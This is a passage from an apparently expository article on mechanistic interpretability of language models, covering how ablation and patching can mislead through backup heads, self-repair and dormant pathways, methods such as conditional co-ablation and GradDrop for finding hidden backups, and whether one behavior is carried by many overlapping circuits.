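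Spoofing makes a component look more important than it is, while compensation does the opposite. A moderate ablation effect could therefore come from a minor component with a badly chosen replacement or from a major one with a good backup. Optimal ablation reduces only the error from spoofing. It measures how well the model can do without a component, and later components can still compensate, so a component with a perfect backup would score close to zero.

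Setting neurons to zero can produce convincing but misleading evidence about what they do. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, that seemed important for choosing the right capital city from two options. Zeroing them reduced the model's margin for the right answer by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. On new questions, zeroing the selected neurons reduced the margin by 24 percent. But the answers hardly changed when Yavuz gave these neurons the values they take on other capital questions, which suggests that they don't store knowledge about capitals.

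The neurons' values are nearly the same on every question, typically varying by about 0.12 around a size of 2.5. The answer depends on this steady signal, but there is no evidence that it carries information about any particular city. Comparing the group with random neurons could not reveal this, because random neurons don't supply the steady signal either.

The choice of corrupted prompt also affects how closely noising and denoising agree. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the two methods rank the heads of GPT-2 small very similarly when the corrupted sentence only swaps the two names, with a rank correlation of 0.92. When it uses three unrelated names, the correlation falls to 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. They show mathematically that the interaction between a component and the rest of the model depends on how nonlinear the later computation is and on how far the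 change of prompt moves the component and the rest of the model, both of which move little when the prompts are similar.

However, choosing similar prompts to avoid interactions can hide heads that rank highly with other prompts. With swapped names, noising would leave all four induction heads out of the top 26, although head 5.5 ranks second with unrelated names. This is probably because the swapped sentence still contains a repeated name, so these heads do much the same thing in both runs. Ahmad and colleagues' dose scale is another way to describe how strongly the result depends on the replacement.

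A circuit-finding method can do well on artificial test models without being able to handle redundancy. Researchers evaluate these methods on small transformers compiled from hand-written programs because the right answer is known. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 such transformers and found no interaction in 99 of them.

### Effects that run through a dormant pathway

Interventions can also make a component look important by activating a pathway that the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes this problem for subspace patching, in which a researcher replaces only the part of a layer's activity that lies along a chosen direction. Researchers use this method to find where a model stores specific information, such as the position of a name.

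A network with three hidden neurons shows how this can go wrong. For an input x, the neurons take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is

output = 0 × first neuron + 2 × second neuron + 1 × third neuron

The first neuron varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second has a strong connection to the output but is always 0. Only the third contributes to the output. On an input of 3, the neurons' values are (3, 0, 3) and the output is 3. On an input of 5, they are (5, 0, 5) and the output is 5.

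Now suppose a researcher runs the network on 3 and patches in the activity from 5, but only along the direction in which the first two neurons rise together. The two runs differ by (2, 0, 2), and the component of this difference along that direction is (1, 1, 0). The patched neurons are therefore (4, 1, 3), and the output is 2 × 1 + 3 = 5, the same as if the patch had replaced the third neuron's activity. The researcher could conclude that the first two neurons carry the input to the output, though neither does so in any normal run.

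*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports a similar result from Makelov's team in a real model. Patching one direction in an MLP layer reduced the logit difference on the Mary-and-John task by 46.7 percent, but patching the whole layer, which includes that direction, increased it by 8 percent. Checking that the patched activity has a normal size would not expose the problem, because the patch is never larger than the natural difference between the two runs.

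Makelov and colleagues suggest removing the disconnected part of the direction and patching only the rest. In the example, that leaves the second neuron, which is 0 on every input, so patching it has no effect and the illusion disappears. They also recommend checking how much this remaining part varies across ordinary inputs.

Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that effects of this kind can still be meaningful. Whether they are depends on the claim. An effect that runs through a dormant pathway supports the claim that a researcher can control the model's answer through a certain direction, but not the claim that the model normally uses that direction to produce its answer.

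Ablation raises the same question about backups. When the name movers are ablated, backup heads supply part of the answer, which shows that they can do this but not that they do it in the intact model. Unlike the second neuron in the example network, which is inactive on every input, GPT-2 small's backup heads are active on other text and slightly active even on this task. A pathway that looks dormant on one set of sentences may be used regularly on other text, so testing for dormancy requires a wide range of inputs.

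### When the main parts still stand out

These errors would matter less if researchers needed only a rough ranking. Rushing and Nanda argue that finding a circuit requires sorting components into important and unimportant ones, not measuring each effect precisely. A few components matter far more than the rest, so if repair is incomplete, they still rank highest even when their measured effects shrink a lot. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point about the 70 percent repair in the Chinchilla model. A component that keeps 30 percent of a large effect can usually still be detected.

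Suppose, for example, that a researcher keeps every head whose removal costs at least 0.1 logits:

| Head | Direct effect | Share repaired | Measured loss | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading head | 2.00 | 70% | 0.60 | Yes |
| Borderline head with a backup | 0.25 | 70% | 0.075 | No |
| Borderline head without a backup | 0.12 | 0% | 0.12 | Yes |
| Typical head | 0.01 | 0% | 0.01 | No |

The argument holds for the leading head but not for the borderline ones. The head with the backup contributes twice as much as the one without, yet only the weaker head is included in the circuit. The ranking would stay correct if the network repaired the same share of every head's effect, but Rushing and Nanda found that this share varies widely between heads. They accept that researchers may wrongly include or exclude borderline components.

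The Mary-and-John measurements partly support the defense. The interaction removes 89 percent of head 9.9's denoising effect, but the head still ranks twelfth of 144, so a search for the top 26 heads would find it. The same search would miss at least one of the four backups that most resemble name movers. When repair is only partial, a search is therefore much more likely to find primary components than their backups.

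Overlooking backup components does little harm if the aim is to predict the average result of many different ablations. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) found a clear interaction between primary and backup components when it removed both groups completely, but including this interaction in a predictive model added little accuracy over the range of partial removals it tested. Complete removal of both groups is rare in such a range. For example, if an experimenter removes each of eleven heads with probability one half, all eleven are removed in only one run in 2,048. The study used one sentence template and mean ablation, so the interaction could matter more elsewhere.

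Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that repair may be complete on some narrow tasks. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments on the Mary-and-John task, for example, the three smaller Pythia models made up for the whole direct loss. The defense fails in such cases, even for the leading components, because ranking components by the damage from their removal cannot identify a group whose removal causes no damage.

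Mueller argues that missing a few components matters even when there are many to search, because models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. If so, ablation would systematically miss the components that store those kinds, and the resulting picture of the model would be biased as well as incomplete. Measuring effects on a continuous scale does not avoid this if researchers then apply a threshold to decide what belongs in the circuit.

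The defense doesn't help with claims that a model has lost a capability. Ahmad and colleagues note that evaluations of unlearning, which aims to remove particular knowledge or skills from a trained model, also draw on ablation. Such a claim depends on whether anything left in the model could still do the job, not on which components contribute most. A backup that ranks 128th on the intact model may be enough.

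Even a wrong answer after an ablation is weak evidence that the capability is gone, because the remaining heads may be actively interfering with it. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the 26 heads of the Mary-and-John circuit, part of the fall in the logit difference came from remaining heads that pushed toward the wrong name. Removing those heads as well restored about 1.1 of the 4.75 lost.

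## Finding hidden backups by removing components together

A backup that hardly matters in the intact model becomes important only when an experimenter removes the parts it backs up. Testing every combination is not feasible. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. There are eleven name movers and backups in total, and the heads form more than nine quadrillion sets of that size. In larger models, even removing parts one at a time can take too much computation. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, counted 2.7 billion neurons in Chinchilla 70B on a text of 1,024 tokens, treating each neuron at each position as a separate part that needs its own run of the model to test.

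### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues avoid most of this cost by fixing part of the combination in advance. Their method, conditional co-ablation, starts from a primary set S that the analyst supplies, such as the three name movers. It then looks for heads that matter more once S is gone:

1. Run the intact model on a set of prompts and record the logits.
2. Ablate each remaining head by itself and record how the logits change.
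3. Ablate all of S together and record the logits as a new reference.
4. With S still ablated, ablate each remaining head again and record how the logits change from the new reference.
5. Rank the heads by how much larger the change is in step 4 than in step 2.

Let δ(u) be the change in the logits from ablating head u in the intact model, and δ(u | S) the change from ablating it when S is already gone. The score is

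growth = E(δ(u | S)) − E(δ(u))

where E measures the size of a change. A head that is equally important in both states gets a score of zero, however important it is.

E reduces the changes in about 50,000 logits to one number. If vᵢ is the change in token i's logit and pᵢ is the token's probability in the intact model, then

E(v) = Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)², where v̄ = Σ pᵢ vᵢ

E is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by probability and averaged over prompts. It is zero if all logits shift by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. If one token's logit changes by 1 and the others stay the same, E is 0.25 when that token has probability 0.5 and about 0.001 when it has probability 0.001. The calculation doesn't use the right answer, so the prompts don't need labels.

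For GPT-2 small, with 141 heads left to test, the method takes 283 ablated runs over the prompts. With 48 prompts on a single GPU, the scan took 6 seconds for GPT-2 small and 6 minutes for Llama 3.1 8B.

### Why a dormant backup can look irrelevant

Gong and colleagues prove that measuring one part at a time in the intact model can't always reveal a backup. Their example has a primary path, a backup b and an irrelevant part n. Let q be 1 while the primary path is present and 0 once it is removed. Both b and n have an activity of 1, which ablation sets to 0. The support for the answer is

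support = q + (1 − q) × b

In the intact model q is 1, so the support is 1 whatever the value of b. Ablating b therefore changes nothing, and the gradient of the support with respect to b is zero. The same is true of n, which doesn't appear in the formula. The two parts have the same activity, ablation effect and gradient, so any score calculated from these three measurements is equal for both. Removing the primary path sets q to 0, which makes the support equal to b. Ablating b now lowers the support from 1 to 0, while ablating n still has no effect.

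The proof applies only to scores based on those three measurements. An analyst examining the weights could tell b from n, because only b connects to the output. The backup in the proof is also completely inactive in the intact model, whereas the backups in GPT-2 small are slightly active.

### How growth adds up interactions

The interaction between two parts is the loss from removing both, minus the losses from removing each one alone. Suppose that removing a primary head s costs 0.2 logits, removing a backup u costs 0.1, and removing both costs 2.0. The interaction is

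2.0 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 1.7

Conditional co-ablation gives the same number by a different calculation. With s removed, the damage from also removing u is 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8, which is 1.7 more than the 0.1 in the intact model.

With two primary heads, s₁ and s₂, the increase in u's effect is the sum of three terms:

increase = I(u, s₁) + I(u, s₂) + I(u, s₁, s₂)

The last term is the part of the joint loss that the single losses and the pairs don't explain. It can be the only nonzero term. Suppose that any one of the three heads is enough to produce the answer, which is worth 2 logits. Removing one or two heads has no effect, so every pair has an interaction of zero, but removing all three loses the 2 logits. A search through all pairs would find nothing, but removing both primary heads increases u's effect by 2 logits. Gong and colleagues prove that, for a primary set of any size, this increase equals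 the sum of all interactions between u and the members of the set. The method measures only this sum, not the separate terms.

The sum is exact for the change in the logits, but the score compares squared sizes, which can alter the ranking. For a single logit difference, ignoring constant factors, a head whose effect rises from 1.0 to 1.5 scores 1.25, while a dormant head whose effect rises from 0 to 1.0 scores only 1. The score also misses changes of direction, because it compares only the sizes of the two effects. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements, for example, negative head 10.7 works against the right answer in the intact model but helps it by 0.27 once the name movers are removed.

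Heads that work in a chain should have a negative score, because each matters less once the other is removed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found negative scores for all 36 pairs of one S-inhibition head and one of the nine heads that detect the repeated name. Ranking heads by how much their importance grows when another head is removed puts chained heads at the bottom and backups at the top.

### How well it finds the known backups

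Gong and colleagues tested the method on the Mary-and-John circuit, using the three name movers as the primary set. They measured success by ROC-AUC, the probability that a ranking puts a randomly chosen known backup above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Heads ranked by | State of the model | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head | Intact | 0.603 |
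| Gradient estimate with GradDrop | Intact | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating the head | Name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Growth in the gradient estimate | Both | 0.938 |
| Growth in the ablation effect (conditional co-ablation) | Both | 0.941 |
| Change in direct effect on the two names | Both | 0.971 |
| Ratio of the two ablation effects | Both | 0.984 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states, and the choice of measure matters less. A version that added up only the pair interactions scored 0.927, so interactions among three or more components add little in this circuit. That version needed 567 runs instead of 283.

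The change in direct effect scores higher than conditional co-ablation, but it requires knowing which two names to compare. It also resembles the measure that Wang and colleagues used to identify the backups, which gives it an advantage on their list. When Gong and colleagues used their own list of five backups, which they made without removing any heads, the two methods scored almost the same, at 0.985 and 0.983.

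With only eight known backups among 141 heads, a ranking can have a high ROC-AUC and still contain mistakes near the top. Four of the eight highest-ranked heads were known backups, and the top twenty contained six. A random ranking would average about half a backup in the top eight, so this is a strong result, but taking only the top eight would still miss half the known backups. The other four heads aren't necessarily errors, since the known backups account for only about half of the repair.

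Some methods that use only the intact model also do well. Ranking heads by how much they attend from the last word to the indirect object scored 0.96, and ranking them by how closely their output strength varies with that of the name movers scored 0.93. Neither result contradicts the proof, because these methods use attention patterns or compare heads with one another. Part of their success comes from favoring late heads, since all the known backups are in the last three layers. When ranking only the heads in those layers, the two methods scored 0.79 and 0.78, compared with 0.91 for conditional co-ablation.

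### Choosing the primary set

Conditional co-ablation can't identify the primary set on its own. To test how much the choice of set matters, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in harm to the answer, overall change in the output, and depth in the network. With these wrong sets, the ROC-AUC fell to about 0.40, which is below chance. The method's results therefore depend on which heads are removed, not only on how badly their removal damages the model.

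Supplying only one of the three name movers as the primary set did little harm, and the score was still 0.94. Adding unrelated heads to the full set lowered the score more, to 0.92 with one extra head and 0.74 with four.

If a head's effect grows after an ablation, the head wasn't necessarily dormant before it. Ahmad and colleagues point out that most searches for compensating parts find them only after a deletion, although the coupling may already exist in the intact model. Gong and colleagues' data support this. They weakened the name movers in steps of 25 percent and measured the average loss from also ablating one backup. It rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. These increases are nearly equal and show no sign of backups turning on suddenly, though averaging over backups could hide a sudden change.

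### Whether the selected heads carry the repair

Gong and colleagues then tested whether the highest-ranked heads support the answer. After removing the name movers, they held the top eight heads at their outputs from the intact model, and the margin for the right name fell by a further 0.90. Holding eight random heads fixed reduced it by 0.27 on average, with wide variation.

In this test, the selected heads contributed to the repair, but other sets of heads contributed more. Holding the eight heads with the highest GradDrop scores at their normal output caused a loss of 1.36, although none of them is a known backup. The loss was 1.97 for the eight heads whose output varied most closely with the name movers'. Negative heads may explain some of these large losses, because holding head 10.7 at its normal output keeps its suppression of the right name from weakening.

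Next, they repeated Wang and colleagues' completeness test, but only for the removal of the name movers. They measured incompleteness as the difference between the drop in the full model's margin and the drop in the circuit's. A circuit without backups scored 0.47. Adding the top eight heads cut this to 0.24, lower than the documented circuit's 0.30, while adding eight random heads gave 0.50. Heads chosen only for their effect in the damaged model did even better, at 0.18. A low score therefore doesn't show that a method has found the right heads, and a circuit that passes this test could still fail when other heads are removed.

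A more specific test compares the effect of removing the name movers and the selected heads with the effect of removing the name movers and the known backups. If the selected heads play the same role as the backups, the results should match. For the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation, the margins differed by 0.99 on average, compared with 1.24 for random heads and 1.71 for heads chosen by their effect in the damaged model. A difference of 0.99 is more than a third of the intact margin and only modestly smaller than the difference for random heads, though Gong and colleagues call it a close match. The predicted probabilities matched better, with a KL divergence of 0.17 compared with 0.47 for random heads.

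### How cancellation hides parts from gradients

Gradient methods avoid running the model once for every part. Attribution patching estimates the effect of resample ablation as

estimated effect = (replacement output − original output) · gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the model's score changes with each number in the part's output. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes the gradients, give an estimate for every part of the model.

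Kramár and colleagues identified two situations in which these estimates miss important parts, and their method, AtP*, corrects for both. One is when a part's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, as they do under self-repair. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 1.0 and an indirect effect of −0.90, so its total effect is 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10 percent, giving −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

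GradDrop is the correction for cancellation. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output, and then averages the absolute values of the estimates. Suppose the head is in layer 5 of a 12-layer model and all the compensation runs through layer 8. The passes then give the following estimates:

| Layer blocked | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
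| 5 (the head's own layer) | 0 |
| 8 (the compensating layer) | 1.00 |
| Each of the other ten | 0.01 |

The values add up to 1.10. GradDrop divides this by 11 instead of 12, because blocking the head's own layer always gives zero, and the result is 0.10. This equals the true total effect only by coincidence. If compensation were perfect, the total effect would be zero, but GradDrop would still give the head a score of about 0.09. It can therefore reveal a primary component whose loss the network fully repairs.

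Kramár and colleagues tested this on neurons in Pythia-12B. Of the three badly underestimated neurons that GradDrop corrected most, two had direct effects about 5 and 12 times their total effects, as expected if direct and indirect effects cancel. The third had no direct effect, so its underestimate must have another cause, perhaps cancellation between two indirect routes. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts, since the cancellation tends to vary between prompts.

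GradDrop can't reveal a perfectly dormant backup, because it changes only the backward pass. In Gong and colleagues' example, q stays at 1 and the gradient for b stays at zero whichever layer GradDrop blocks. This helps explain why GradDrop scored only 0.665 on the known backups, but 0.938 when Gong and colleagues ran it with and without the name movers and took the difference.

The other situation arises when a head already gives nearly all its attention to one position. A small change in the attention score then has little effect, so the gradient is close to zero even if a large change would have a large effect. To handle this, AtP* recalculates the attention weights after the change and uses the gradient only for the steps that follow.

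Attention can also compensate within a single head. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* gives an example with three positions that have attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and carry the values 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is 1. Suppressing the first position moves its weight to the second, which carries the same value, so the output stays at 1. Only suppressing both positions changes it. If sⱼ is the attention weight of position j, and gⱼ is how strongly that weight affects the final logit, the gradient for the position's attention score is

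gradient = sⱼ × Σ sₖ (gⱼ − gₖ)

The gradient for an attention score is close to zero whenever all the positions with substantial weights contribute the same thing. The paper's method, GIM, spreads attention more evenly during the backward pass, so that positions with other values count for more and the gradient no longer vanishes. On a benchmark of circuit-finding methods, GIM averaged 2.13 on one measure of circuit quality, compared with 1.56 for the best earlier method with results on every task. On a second measure, the two methods were about level. GIM assumes that an intervention always affects all the interacting attention scores together, an assumption the researchers describe as naive.

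### Removing many parts at random

Random sampling can reveal interactions without a primary set. An experimenter removes each part with probability p, many times over, and compares the average loss in runs with and without a given part. If parts interact only in pairs, Kramár and colleagues show that the expected difference is

expected difference = the part's own effect + p × the sum of its interactions

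For the earlier backup, which has an effect of 0.1 and an interaction of 1.7, removing half the parts at a time gives an estimated effect of 0.1 + 0.5 × 1.7 = 0.95. Kramár and colleagues treat the extra term as a bias and use sampling mainly to check whether gradient estimates have missed any large effects. The bias helps in finding backups because it makes redundant parts stand out, but it doesn't show which part a backup can replace.

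*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) removed 75 percent of the heads at a time to reduce distortion from interactions between heads. Removing single heads made little difference on most examples. When the researchers varied the proportion, they found smaller circuits that were equally faithful and complete by removing more than half the heads at a time.

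A large joint effect doesn't always mean that parts compensate for one another. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied how models answer questions about images that conflict with their prior knowledge. In Qwen-VL 7B, the researchers removed 21 heads that promote the answer based on prior knowledge. In 85.5 percent of the examples where this changed the model's answer, removing any single one of those heads left the answer unchanged. But removing a single head still lowered the margin of the answer based on prior knowledge, as one would expect if the heads' effects add up without the heads responding to one another. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3 percent, and one head accounted for most of the group's effect.

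### Whether induction heads have backups

Rushing and Nanda had the impression that networks don't compensate for the loss of induction heads. Gong and colleagues' work is relevant here because they used induction heads, as well as name movers, as a primary set.

In GPT-2 small, they tested name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate token heads as primary sets, using three prompt templates for each. After removing a set, they held one other head at a time at its normal output and recorded the further loss as that head's share of the repair. On prompts not used for scoring, growth correlated positively with this share in 11 of the 12 cases. The correlations were weak, averaging 0.20 for name movers, 0.19 for induction heads, 0.07 for S-inhibition heads and 0.03 for duplicate token heads. The induction result suggests that some heads respond to the loss of induction heads,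 but a correlation doesn't show how much they repair.

Gong and colleagues also studied eight other models from six families, with 160 million to 8 billion parameters. In each, they removed the four strongest induction heads and ten more heads, then measured how much worse the model became at continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens. Choosing the ten extra heads by conditional co-ablation made the drop in performance 1.9 to 22.5 times as large as choosing them at random, depending on the model.

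Ratios this large mean that much of the ability to copy survived the removal of the four strongest induction heads, and that other identifiable heads supported it. This counts against the idea that a few dedicated heads do all the copying. It doesn't establish self-repair, because the other heads may have contributed just as much before the four were removed.

The comparison with other methods suggests that many of these heads were already active in the intact model. Averaged over the six families, removing the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did 6.70 times as much damage as removing random heads. The ratio was 6.86 for AtP*, which used only the intact model, and 4.20 for ranking heads by their separate ablation effects. Conditional co-ablation beat the separate ranking on average only because of Qwen2.5-7B, where the ratios were 22.5 and 3.2. Without that model, conditional co-ablation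 averages 3.55 and the separate ranking 4.41. The large gap in Qwen2.5-7B is what one would expect from hidden backups, but AtP* reached 22.4 there, so the important heads can't have been completely dormant in the intact model.

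## Whether one behavior is carried by many overlapping mechanisms

Removing components together reveals backups that single ablations miss, which lengthens the list of components involved in a behavior. In the Mary-and-John task, the list is still incomplete after eleven name movers and backups. A list that keeps growing could mean that the behavior has no compact explanation, or that many components follow one simple rule, in which case a short explanation would cover them all.

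### Heads that a model can do without

Researchers knew that transformers contain removable parts before anyone described self-repair. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, deleted attention heads from trained models and found that they could remove a large share of them without losing much performance. One of the models was BERT, a Google language model with 144 heads. In the same year, Voita and colleagues pruned heads during training. According to Kadem and Zheng, each head had a switch that training could turn off, and a penalty encouraged the model to use fewer heads.

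A head can be removable without duplicating another head. It may have nothing to do with the task, or matter only on inputs that the test rarely includes. It may also contribute too little to change the answer by itself. If the right answer leads by 3 logits and a head supplies 0.5 of that lead, removing the head leaves the answer unchanged even if no other component does the same work. Michel and colleagues also found early evidence that part of the benefit of having many heads comes during training, so a head could be unnecessary in the finished model without having a duplicate.

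Two heads can each be removable without being duplicates. To establish duplication, an experimenter has to show that either head can do the job and that removing both does much more harm than expected from removing each one separately.

### Four kinds of redundancy

Researchers use "redundancy" for at least four different things, and each needs its own test:

| Kind | Test | What it adds to an explanation |
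|---|---|---|
| Active copies | Keep one copy, remove the others, hold later components fixed, and check that the answer survives | A longer list of parts, if all copies work the same way |
| Idle backups | Check that a component contributes little in the intact model and more once the primary components are gone | A condition for when the backup matters |
| Relaxing opposition | Check that a component opposes the answer in the intact model and opposes it less as an earlier signal weakens | A slope for each opposing component |
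| Alternative circuits | Find several circuits that score equally well, then test whether they compute the same thing | Nothing, if they do; a separate account of each, if they don't |

The test for active copies holds later components fixed because a backup could otherwise compensate and make one copy look sufficient. Conditional co-ablation is a search based on the test for idle backups. The name movers are the closest example of active copies, though no experiment has shown that each of them suffices alone.

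Idle backups and opposition that weakens complicate an explanation but don't make it long. For example, one sentence can say that several heads copy the name that appears once, and that some of them copy it more strongly when the others are missing. Ahmad and colleagues likewise describe a counterweight's response with a straight line, which takes only two numbers. An explanation becomes long only if the copies or alternative circuits work in different ways, or if the model uses a different set of parts for each input.

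Researchers disagree most about how to interpret alternative circuits for the same behavior. One interpretation is that the computation is spread so widely that any circuit is an arbitrary selection from it. The other is that the model runs a single algorithm with interchangeable parts, so the circuits would look the same if described more coarsely.

### Nearly separate circuits for one task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, argue that many overlapping mechanisms carry a single behavior. They searched GPT-2 small for circuits, meaning sets of connections between components, that could do the Mary-and-John task with every other connection set to zero. They measured a circuit's accuracy as the share of sentences on which it gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its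 connections.

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Connections kept | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of all connections | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share only 96 connections, or 4.1 percent of the 2,351 that appear in either. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. On eight other test sets, including ones on grammar and code documentation, pairs of accurate circuits overlapped by 5 to 11 percent. Chen and colleagues ran 20 searches on the Mary-and-John task. The circuits averaged 99.6 percent accuracy, but of the 7,382 connections that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in all of them.

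The components overlap much more than the connections do. Circuits A and B share 64 percent of the components (attention heads, parts of heads and MLP layers) that either one uses. This is partly because each circuit, though it uses few of the model's connections, uses about 70 percent of its components, so random selection alone would give an overlap of about 54 percent.

Chen and colleagues conclude that both circuits are already active in the intact model, unlike backups that respond to an ablation. Their removal results make it unlikely that the two are independent copies. Removing circuit A leaves the rest of the model in place, including 1,193 of circuit B's 1,289 connections, yet accuracy falls to about the level of guessing between two names. Either the 96 shared connections are essential, or the rest of the model interferes with what remains of B. The search also favored circuits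 whose removal causes failure, so it may have selected the connections that both circuits need.

### A circuit of three connections

Chen and colleagues extracted a circuit with only three connections from those common to many circuits, and it still chose the right name 86.7 percent of the time. The connections run from the token encodings to the first MLP layer, from that layer to head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output. In the intact model, head 10.7 is the copy-suppressing head, which lowers the score of the right name.

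The connections suggest that the circuit finds the answer by counting names. Everything that normally feeds head 10.7's queries and keys is zero, so the head receives information about what to write but none about where to attend. It should therefore attend equally to every word and lower the score of every name it finds. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the score of "John" should fall further. This explanation is inferred from the wiring, but if it is right, the circuit uses the head differently from the intact model, where the head lowers the right name's score. Good performance by an isolated circuit would then be poor evidence that the model normally works that way.

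Chen and colleagues also argue that none of the three connections is indispensable. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 percent or higher, while removing any two reduced it to about 31 percent. The second result is puzzling because the three connections form a chain, and removing one already breaks it.

Removing all three connections from the circuits they had already found reduced average accuracy to 52.3 percent. When they excluded the three from the search, it returned no circuit with an accuracy above 80 percent. They found good circuits without the three connections only after separating sentences that name the recipient first from sentences that name the recipient second. But within either group, the right name is always in the same place, so a circuit could succeed by copying the name in that position without identifying which name is repeated. These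 circuits may therefore solve an easier task.

Circuits overlap more when the definition of success is stricter. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues first required circuits only to give the right answer, and the least similar pair of Mary-and-John circuits shared 6 percent of their connections. When they instead required each circuit to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, the lowest overlap was 34 percent. Some of the variety among circuits evidently arises because many partial solutions can pass the looser test.

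### What the theorem assumes

Chen and colleagues also prove that nearly separate circuits can exist, under four assumptions:

- The model has no normalization layers.
- Each connection's effect on the logits is approximately fixed, so a circuit's effect is the sum of the effects of its connections.
- The right answer leads by a minimum margin on every prompt, and a circuit's logits differ from the full model's by less than half that margin.
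- Two sets of connections with little overlap have nearly equal total effects.

If the right name leads by 3 logits and no logit moves by 1.5 or more, no other token can overtake it. Both circuits therefore give the same answers as the full model.

Most of the proof is a counting argument for the last assumption. The argument divides the possible values of each logit into bins. If there are more circuits of a given size than combinations of bins, at least two circuits must fall into the same combination, so their effects are nearly equal. GPT-2 small has 156 attention heads and MLP layers, which form about 10⁴⁷ subsets. With 100 bins per logit, the combinations outnumber the subsets beyond about 20 logits, and the argument fails. Two names on ten sentences already give 20 logits. Requiring that the two circuits barely overlap lowers the limit further.

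The counting argument shows only that two circuits resemble each other, so the theorem has to assume separately that they resemble the full model. The assumption of fixed effects is also least plausible when 96 percent of a model's connections are removed, since even a single ablation changes what later heads and normalization layers do. The theorem shows that a circuit need not be unique, but experiments are needed to show how often real models have several.

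### Different circuits with the same function

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits that look different also do different things. They used a task in which the model copies from a random sequence. After seeing A B C D, some unrelated tokens and then A B C again, it should predict D. The rule is the same whatever the tokens are. They drew the tokens from four groups, ranging from rare to very common, and added a control group that mixed all four. They created three new datasets for each group and extracted one circuit for each dataset from each of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), which gave 75 circuits.

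Circuits from different groups shared 37 to 76 percent of their connections, depending on the model. Two circuits from the same group shared only 1 to 3 percentage points more, so most of the variation was unrelated to how common the tokens were.

Makou and colleagues then looked at the connections that appeared for only one group. They started from the connections found for all five groups, added those specific to one group, and measured how much accuracy improved on each group's data:

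transfer = average improvement on the other groups / improvement on the group itself

Transfer ranged from 81 percent in the smallest model to 97 percent in the largest. In Pythia-1.4B, the added connections raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own group and by 0.733 on the others. Transfer would be near 0 if the added connections handled only rare tokens, for example.

The connections common to all five groups were not enough by themselves, recovering only 14 percent of a full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-1.4B. But the connections common to at least three groups closed at least 99 percent of the remaining gap in every model with more than 70 million parameters.

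Suppose a job needs any two of the parts a, b and c, and three searches return the circuits {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}. No part is in all three circuits, though they all do the same job with parts from the same small set. Chen and colleagues' finding that 20 circuits have almost nothing in common therefore doesn't show that the circuits work differently. Counting the connections that recur in most of the 20 would be a better check.

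In the copying task, the shared connections also match a known algorithm in which previous token heads and induction heads work together. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads that had the attention pattern expected of induction heads were in the core common to all five groups.

Makou and colleagues also moved the residual stream at the last position from one prompt to another. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the output followed the transferred stream at least 94 percent of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same group. This is limited evidence of a common mechanism, because the transfer worked best in late layers, such as layer 21 of 24 in Pythia-1.4B, where the stream may already contain the answer. Two different mechanisms could write their answers in the same format.

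### Could the test have detected two mechanisms?

A failure to find different mechanisms means little if the method can't detect them. Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt indicated whether the model should copy a token from the prompt or answer from a table it had memorized in training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and that the memorized answers depended on MLP layers.

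The same analysis then separated the two rules in all six models. Circuits for the same rule shared 79 percent of their connections and worked almost perfectly on each other's data. Circuits for different rules shared 21 percent, and adding the connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other (the transfer score averaged −0.06).

This makes the copying result more convincing, but two mechanisms in a large pretrained model might be much less distinct than these. The results also depend on how the researchers replaced missing signals. They used resampled values for most tests, but when they used zeros, circuits in the larger models barely worked, so the comparison was uninformative. A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement found transfer of 94 to 99 percent.

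Makou and colleagues distinguish three reasons circuits can vary: the search is unstable, several small circuits can do the same job, or the model contains several independent pathways. Their results directly support the first two. They regard independent pathways as possible but unproven, and say testing for them would require ablating several circuits. For copying, the evidence favors a compact algorithm, but it doesn't show whether the model runs it through one pathway or several.

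### Several mechanisms in one circuit

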